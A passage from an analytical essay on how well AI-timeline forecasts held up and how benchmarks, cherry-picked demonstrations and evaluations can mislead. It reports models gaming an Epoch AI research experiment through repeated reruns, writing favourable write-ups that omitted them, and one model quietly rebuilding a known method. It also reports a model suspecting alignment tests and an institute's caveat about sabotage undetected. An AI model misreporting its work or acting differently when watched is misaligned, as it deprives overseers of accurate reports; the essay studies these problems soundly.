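| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts (tournament, 2022) | Superforecasters 20.1%, specialists 43.5% | Higher score than expected |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold (tournament, 2022) | Superforecasters 2.3%, specialists 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Write a high school history essay (surveys) | 2023 in the first survey, 2025 in the second | 2023 |
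| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert (2022 survey) | 2027 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans (2016 survey) | 2021 or 2022 | Not shown |

The large miss on MATH in the Hypermind contest depended on a single paper. Ajeya Cotra pointed out that Google published Minerva's score one day before the deadline. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 13% would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters underestimated what was possible in mid-2022, but the contest could easily have failed to show that.

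Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the contestants did, but his 2022 forecasts for the following summer were close on both tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, found that his forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated in his experiment. The Hypermind superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

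The tournament's forecasts are especially useful for judging the 2022 updates because, by the time the forecasters finished, PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato had been public for more than five months, and Minerva for four. They could have seen all the examples and scores, and they still expected too little progress in AI. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so their error wasn't general pessimism about technology.

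Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The Forecasting Research Institute based this result on all 38 questions with known answers, many of them about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't show that the rule would have been more accurate than the forecasters on the AI questions alone.

Spending on training is a clearer case of forecasters rejecting a trend. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' estimate of current spending as $35 million, growing by 6 to 11% a year. The research group Epoch estimated growth of 34 to 91% a year. If the computing power used in training kept doubling every six months, as Barnett described, while its price fell by 30% a year, a $35 million run would become a $1.3 billion run after three and a half years. At 11% annual growth in spending, it would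 become a run of about $50 million.

Ajeya Cotra predicted in August 2023 that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Both groups in the tournament had expected the most expensive run in 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million.

### Did the survey experts get worse?

The results of the two AI Impacts surveys seem stranger. By Alexander's count, the 2016 researchers guessed six milestones too early and six too late, with no clear bias. The 2022 researchers answered the same questions, and nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none arrived after.

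The nine-to-zero score partly reflects when he checked. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so he could count milestones that had arrived earlier than forecast but not any that would arrive later.

The experts' forecasts were still poor. At least three of the nine milestones had already happened when they answered, including a poker program's 2019 victory over champions, which they expected in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, when the experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

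Alexander suspected that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, regardless of the current year. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the surveys, which were six years apart. It would have moved six years later if everyone had repeated the same number of years. He found Metaculus better than nothing on AI questions too, although it beat a simple baseline by less on those than on questions in general.

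*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, raised the possibility that AI experts would predict less accurately than crude extrapolation, as political experts had. It also gave a reason for hope, which was that progress in many technical fields had been regular enough for AI experts to use in their predictions. Six years later, AI experts apparently made little use of that regularity.

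### Three claims inside one update

People who moved their timelines in 2022 could have been relying on any of three claims, and these have fared differently.

Later measurements mostly refute the idea that the systems of 2022 were about as reliable as their examples suggested. In Conwell and Ullman's test, participants judged that only about 22% of DALL-E 2's pictures matched their prompts, and PaLM got 42% of its grade-school mathematics problems wrong. The measurements don't refute the idea for tasks such as PaLM's joke explanations, where nobody outside Google measured the failure rate, or for the many familiar tasks on which Gato did well.

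Another 2022 update was that AI would improve on tests faster than people expected. This was right by a wide margin for language and mathematics, but not for household robots. The contest, the tournament, the second survey and the bet all support the update, though they aren't fully independent, since the same few models produced most of the surprises.

The last claim is about dates for AGI or transformative AI, and most of those forecasts can't be checked yet. The fire alarm author's window of three to seven years runs until April 2029. The post never defined "extremely dangerous levels of capability", so people could disagree about whether AI has already reached them. One outcome also can't prove a forecast of just over 30% right or wrong.

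The current Metaculus median for weakly general AI is September 2027. If that is right, the forecast of 2043 made at the start of April 2022 was about sixteen years too late, and the forecast of 2033 made in the middle of that month was about six years too late. But one forecast can't verify another, and passing the question's four tests is a much lower bar than replacing human workers.

Forecasts that use more demanding definitions are further from being resolved. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's superforecasters gave 2060 as their median date for a system that passes a somewhat harder set of tests than the Metaculus one. They gave it only a 5% chance of arriving before about 2035. The AI specialists' median was 2046, but only nine of them answered.

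In a survey after the tournament, the researchers defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows to more than 15% above its previous peak. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, and experts gave it 16%. No such year has happened yet. The forecasters' poor record on benchmarks is a reason to trust these numbers less, but it doesn't show what the right numbers are. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

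Barnett separated the last two claims more clearly than most. After losing the bet, he said his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war or other factors to delay the transformation after AI reached the exam milestone, though he thought it was most likely to happen in the 2030s.

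### Does being right vindicate the evidence?

After Barnett conceded the bet, one reader argued that it had tested the short-timeline claim and failed to refute it, so people should now believe the claim and expect AGI-level danger between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy.

He was right that the inference is too strong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, and thinks two of the milestones are 95% likely to be met by 2026 if it is near and 50% likely if it is far off. The lost bet should then raise her estimate that AGI is near to 32%. But Barnett's retrospective suggests that the milestones were likely to be met even if AGI is far off. If the chance of that was really 80%, her estimate should rise only to 23%.

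The showcases have a similar weakness. Because the examples were selected, they might have looked just as good if progress had been about to stall, which makes them weak evidence of fast progress. Someone who predicted rapid progress because of PaLM's joke explanations was right, but could easily be wrong if they reason the same way the next time a company publishes impressive examples.

The reasoning in the fire alarm post has a mixed record. The post relied partly on robotics research, but the bet's unmet milestones are physical tasks. In the discussion of the bet, though, the author named MMLU and APPS as the only two milestones that seemed likely in the post's scenario. The author also explained how AI could become dangerous through software engineering while self-driving cars still didn't work, which fits later events better than the robotics argument does.

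Barnett's case suggests that people who ignored the showcases and read only the benchmark trends might have changed their timelines in the same way. He offered the bet after seeing the April announcements, which plainly had not impressed him. He changed his mind about the bet only after seeing Minerva's score and looking at the MATH problems himself, and even then he said his AGI date had moved earlier by only a few years. He eventually reached much shorter timelines without relying on selected demonstrations.

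But the trends were less obvious in advance than his retrospective suggests. Trends in MMLU scores and computing power did point to rapid progress, but the trend on MATH pointed to slow progress. The researchers who introduced MATH in 2021 had found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who extended that trend in April 2022 would have been badly wrong by the end of June.

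People who read only benchmarks would therefore probably have updated in the same direction, but less in April and more after Minerva. Some would have updated in April because PaLM's announcement included scores that kept improving with model size. People who reacted to the examples reached the same view perhaps two months earlier, which would have mattered only if they had used the time well.

The tournament's superforecasters had access to the scores and still gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result that came in July 2025. In passages of the tournament report that commenters copied under Ajeya Cotra's post, teams explained their low spending forecasts partly by saying they believed that costs had been stable at about $10 million and that current growth couldn't last many more years. Those forecasters expected the trend to end, but they couldn't have worked out when from any number of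 past scores.

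## Is systematic evaluation a better guide to timelines in 2026?

Because demonstrations can mislead, it would have worked fairly well in 2022 to ignore them and trust only evaluations. That's still the better habit, but evaluations have faults too. Burden (2024) argued in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people test a system to predict how it will perform outside the test. A score of 80% predicts little if nobody knows how hard the items were or how closely they resemble the work a forecaster cares about.

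### Tests that stop measuring progress

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so high that their results barely differ. SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, has reached that point. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and noted that at such scores, errors in the test itself become the limit. In one commonly used part of ImageNet, an older collection of labelled pictures, about 6% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous.

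Faulty items can hide large differences between good models. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are impossible to get right. A model that scores 93.9% fails about 1.2% of the sound items, while one that scores 94.9% fails about 0.1%. The first model would get 50 sound items in a row right 56% of the time, and the second 95% of the time. That would be a big step towards automating long jobs, but a chart of scores would show almost no progress.

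Flawed benchmarks seem to be common. In new reviews, the research group Epoch AI verified one benchmark and found three flawed, while four others provided too little information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

Harder tests are expensive to make. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task, to establish how long it takes, would require 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might also soon do well on the new test. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best models had struggled with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, only six months earlier. By October, the best models won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty.

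### Choosing which scores to report

Developers can cherry-pick benchmarks as well as outputs. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI led its June 2026 launch of the model with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Sol scored a record 88.8, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5. The score may be accurate, but a launch is likely to feature a test on which the new model did well.

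The choice of test can also decide which model looks best. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software version it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167, so each company could truthfully advertise its model as the leader on one version.

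If two equally good models took ten benchmarks, and chance alone decided which did better on each, each model would have a 99.9% chance of leading on at least one. Real benchmark results are correlated, so the actual chance would be lower. Still, a record on one test chosen by the developer is weak evidence that a model is better overall. An index that an outsider calculates for every model largely avoids this problem.

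An index still can't provide everything a timeline needs. Lewis (2026) argued in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A model that scores 167 is probably better than one that scores 164, but nobody knows how much better, or whether the next three points would mean a bigger improvement. Forecasters need that information to judge whether AI progress is speeding up.

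### Setting up the test

A poor set-up can make a good model look weak. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol took an ARC test, which uses unfamiliar puzzles. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions from its context. When researchers kept the reasoning and condensed the older material instead, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

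Both runs used the same model, so a forecaster who compared the first score with a newer model's score under the better set-up could mistake a software fix for AI progress. The higher score is probably closer to what Sol can do. But testers who try many set-ups and report only the best one are cherry-picking, which systematic evaluation is meant to avoid.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to see whether it would behave as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In an account of its alignment tests, AISI also acknowledged that its methods might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of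 success.

This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can hide a skill but can't produce a correct proof that is beyond its ability, so any hiding would make advanced AI look further away than it is. The 96% figure shows that testers can no longer assume a model takes the situation at face value, but it doesn't show that Mythos held anything back.

### Inventing a training method

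Test answers can also end up in a model's training data, in which case a score partly measures memory. Epoch AI encountered this problem in an experiment on whether AI could do original research, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge amount of text. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip) for experiments and no internet access.

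Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had seen. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But the method also slowed training, and the task didn't allow part of it. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and counted only the allowed part, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help.

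Both models also cherry-picked by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought that both models had succeeded.

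By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Epoch AI's staff could tell because Astra had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. From the scores alone, Astra's lead over Sol would have seemed to show that AI was getting better at inventing things. The newer models didn't match the paper's results even though they had probably been trained on it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

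The test may have been unfair to AI because it compared the models with a selected human success. SDPO is a published method that worked, while many research ideas fail and never become papers. The test didn't include a human team with the same instructions and 3,000 GPU-hours, and such a team might also have failed. The test shows that these models couldn't match one good published result, but it doesn't measure how far they were from a typical researcher.

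### Success rates at work

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, come closer to everyday research because they cover tasks that the company's researchers gave to its agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

OpenAI also broke the success rate down by type of task. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, the agents would finish it about 20% of the time. A forecast can therefore depend much more on the agents' weakest skill than on their average success rate.

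OpenAI's figures are an imperfect measure of progress because people choose which tasks to give the agents. They may skip tasks that seem hopeless, which would raise the success rate. As the agents improve, people may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

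Hong and colleagues gave three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Many benchmarks compare models with earlier models rather than with people, many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. The second reason is particularly relevant to timelines because developers use automatic checks to reward models in training, so models may improve faster at work that a program can check than at other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically.

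### When one success is enough

Mathematics is also where a single success can be the strongest evidence. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

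This proof would be correct even if Claude had failed a million times first, so selection can't make it false. Selection matters more for PaLM's joke explanations, because readers wanted to use the six good ones to predict how well it would explain another joke. The proof also shows that AI can contribute to mathematics at this level, however many other problems Anthropic's staff may have tried.

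One proof doesn't show how often Claude would solve other problems of this difficulty, though, or that it could have solved this one alone. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To predict when AI will do research without people, a forecaster would need to know how much that guidance mattered.

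A low success rate matters less when failures are easy to recognise and discard. Lewis pointed out that any success rate at making scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and that a better rate would be a bonus. A system that solved one important problem in a thousand attempts would be extremely valuable if a computer could reject the other 999 answers. A payroll system with the same success rate would be useless, and even one that was right 95% of the time might be dangerous, because nobody would check each payment.

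Protein design is between these two cases. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. UA.News, summarising a report in Nature, said about 11% of the designs bound.

If the designs succeed independently, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. An 11% success rate may therefore be useful, though laboratory tests take much longer than checking a proof in Lean. The rate applies to the whole process, because OpenAI says specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Forecasters would have learned much less from a picture of one successful protein, because they couldn't have worked out how many designs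 a laboratory would need to test.

The success rate was much higher on the UK institute's hardest test of computer hacking. In December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. It reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and said that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test therefore shows improvement as well as the newer models' ability.

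The models succeeded in every completed run, but the institute reported that their safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Counting only completed runs may also overstate the success rate if the unfinished runs would have gone worse. The number of runs matters too, because ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. Since the institute disclosed the test conditions, readers can judge how much less impressive the result is than a break-in at a well-defended company.

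### METR's time horizon

The trend that forecasters rely on most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long human experts take to do each of more than a hundred software tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the *time horizon* as the length of task at which a model should succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours should complete half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

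The time horizon avoids several problems with demonstrations because it counts failures, covers a fixed set of tasks, and can be tracked across several years of models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but took about 185 days to double in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He compared this with what very fast progress might have looked like, such as an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, and concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than before, without very large jumps.

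The doubling time seems robust to changes in the analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, including cases in which they failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

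A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so that uncertainty shifts a timeline by only about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible bias that would affect the doubling time itself. If METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert.

A bigger question is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons he estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated that the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

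If the gap between benchmarks and real work stayed at 33 times, real work would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months. That delay would matter a lot for a forecast of automation in 2028, but not much for one in the 2040s. However, Naam thinks the gap is growing. If he is right, forecasts based on the benchmark trend will be too early by more than 20 months, and adding a fixed delay won't correct them.

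The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam derived the longer horizons from the ECI rather than taking them directly from METR's tests. Some requests at work are also impossible or badly specified, an objection he addressed. If no one can complete 15% of requests, an agent needs to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so even an excellent agent could have a very short 80% horizon. It would help if companies measured how often their own staff succeed at the same requests.

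METR has been trying to make its tests more realistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and warned that AI R&D abilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to researchers' daily work, but people have to grade them, so the results depend more on human judgement.

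### Forecasting from an impression

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's trend in its forecasts. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had argued in 2022 that Metaculus forecasters should have changed their forecasts before Gato. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo (2026) called METR's trend flawed but still the best single piece of evidence about when coding would be automated. He brought forward his median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

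Three of Kokotajlo's four reasons were about measurements. The group had switched to a newer version of METR's data, added new models, and estimated that the time horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo's own estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. The fourth reason was his impression of an Anthropic model. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he reduced this to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6".

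Lowering the requirement from three years to one probably had a modest effect on his forecast. It removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, while the forecast moved by about a year and a half in total. This estimate is crude because the group's model is more complicated than steady doubling. But his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the post doesn't mention a similar change to Lifland's requirement, so the measurements seem to have been enough to produce a shift of this size.

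Forecasters have good reasons to use impressions here. No benchmark can directly measure the horizon an automated coder would need, so they have to estimate it by judgment. If a model is more useful than its measured horizon led them to expect, they may have overestimated the horizon needed for full automation. People who use a model every day also see it fail, so their impressions are more like an informal evaluation than a developer's selected demonstrations. Evaluations also take time, so someone who waited for a score could learn about an important new ability months late.

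Kokotajlo also had evidence from paying users of such systems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Customers usually find out about a product's failures, so it's hard to earn that much with a few selected examples. But revenue doesn't measure how close the agent is to replacing engineers.

Opus 4.6 may have been counted twice. The group had already added its measured horizon, along with those of other new models, so its performance had already moved the forecast to an earlier date. Kokotajlo's impression of the model should count separately only for what the measurements missed. He may have had something specific in mind, but other forecasters can't tell from "impressiveness" what it was, or check whether they are relying on the same evidence.

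Impressions are also easy to manipulate, even when no developer chooses the examples. The models in Epoch AI's experiment wrote misleadingly favourable reports on their own research, and a busy user who judged them by those reports would have overrated them. Naam's comparison also suggests that a model with a given benchmark horizon is less useful at work than forecasters assumed, which would be a reason to raise the requirement rather than lower it.

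Still, the change wasn't unreasonable. Kokotajlo published its size and listed it separately from the measurements, so readers can reverse it and keep the rest of the forecast. It would have been better if he had also named in advance the results that would make him go back to three years. Forecasters in 2022 rarely did either, so it's hard to tell how much PaLM's jokes or DALL-E 2's pictures changed their forecasts.

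### What a demonstration should disclose

Developers will keep publishing examples that readers learn from. A short note beside each example could include most of the missing information.

| What to disclose | Why a forecaster needs it | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | To estimate a success rate | Gwern reported how many poems by GPT-2 and GPT-3 had to be read to find a good one |
| How people chose the prompts | To know which tasks the rate applies to | Conwell and Ullman drew most of their DALL-E 2 prompts at random |
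| Human help | To separate the system's ability from its user's | Alpöge acknowledged that he had guided Claude's approach |
| Cost | To judge whether people could afford to repeat the success | The UK institute gave a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Failures | To see whether they are rare, harmless or easy to spot | Marcus and colleagues described all ten pictures for each of their prompts |

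The count of attempts has to include abandoned prompts, because a developer who tries 50 tasks once each and shows the best five has also cherry-picked. Human help includes rewording a prompt after a failure and choosing which of several answers to develop. A useful cost figure includes failed attempts. If each attempt costs $100 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $5,000 on average, not counting the time people spend rejecting the other 49.

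Evaluations need to report how systems fail as well as how often. Two coding agents might both succeed 90% of the time, but if one stops and reports an error when it fails while the other deletes a customer's files, only the first could safely work unsupervised.

Disclosure works best when testers commit to their predictions or prompts before they see the results. CRUX, a Princeton project that tests AI agents on research, had its coauthors record their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research. A developer could similarly publish a list of prompts, or give it to an outsider, before trying them.

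Readers can't always check what a company discloses, and some evidence is commercially sensitive. METR examined internal data on how much Anthropic's models were speeding up AI progress, but Naam complained that Anthropic had made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report. An outside evaluator could still confirm the number of attempts and failures without publishing the underlying work, if the company agreed to this before anyone knew the results.
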